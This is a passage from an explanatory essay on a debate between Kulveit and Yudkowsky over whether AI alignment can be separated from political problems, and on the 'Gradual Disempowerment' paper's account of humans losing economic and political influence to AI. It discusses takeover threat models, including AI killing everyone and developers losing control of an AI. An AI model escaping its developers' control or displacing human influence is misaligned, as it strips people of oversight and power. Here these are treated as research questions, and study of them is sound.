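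Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, objected in the comments. He considered the interface between developers and one AI "hugely more difficult" and more lethal than any other, and different in kind. He argued that stopping an employee from selling the code, or winning over governments, takes skills that have almost nothing to do with building a very intelligent machine that does not kill people. He suspected that researchers with no plan for the technical problem were moving to easier problems and drawing a diagram to connect the two.

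In reply, Kulveit traced the disagreement to whether change would be sudden or continuous. Yudkowsky expected a sharp line between AI too weak to help with alignment and AI strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit argued that if progress was gradual, the most powerful system would still be weaker than the rest of the world combined, and politics would change a great deal before anything decisive happened. AI systems would do some of the alignment research, companies and states would rely on them, and society would try to influence how they worked. The technical problem would then be hard to separate from the political and social ones.

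The reply addresses the charge that the problems are unrelated, but not the claim that one of them is much harder. If developers lose control of an AI early on, it will matter little how well anyone has handled the other interfaces. Another commenter noticed that "continuity" covered several assumptions, including two that don't depend on each other: that progress will be slow, and that some AI will be both safe enough to use and capable enough to help with alignment.

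*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group, describes a mechanism for the interaction, by which people could gradually lose influence, a topic of the 2025 school. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people involved will fall behind those that don't, and there will be less need to keep people content.

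Repairing one of these relationships can damage another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income, the citizens can still buy things, but the state no longer depends on their taxes, and they depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their people. When Kulveit made a similar argument in 2024, Filan brought up Norway and Australia, which are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit answered that good institutions may survive if they come before the wealth, and that he was describing a tendency. That leaves some hope for countries that are already democracies, although AI, unlike oil, could also replace their civil servants and soldiers.

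The argument also bears on Yudkowsky's objection, because it applies even if every AI does exactly what its developers intended. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, since companies might struggle to pay for the progress if their customers had no wages. Kulveit and colleagues have a possible answer in their bleaker scenarios, where the economy keeps growing because AI systems account for most of the demand.
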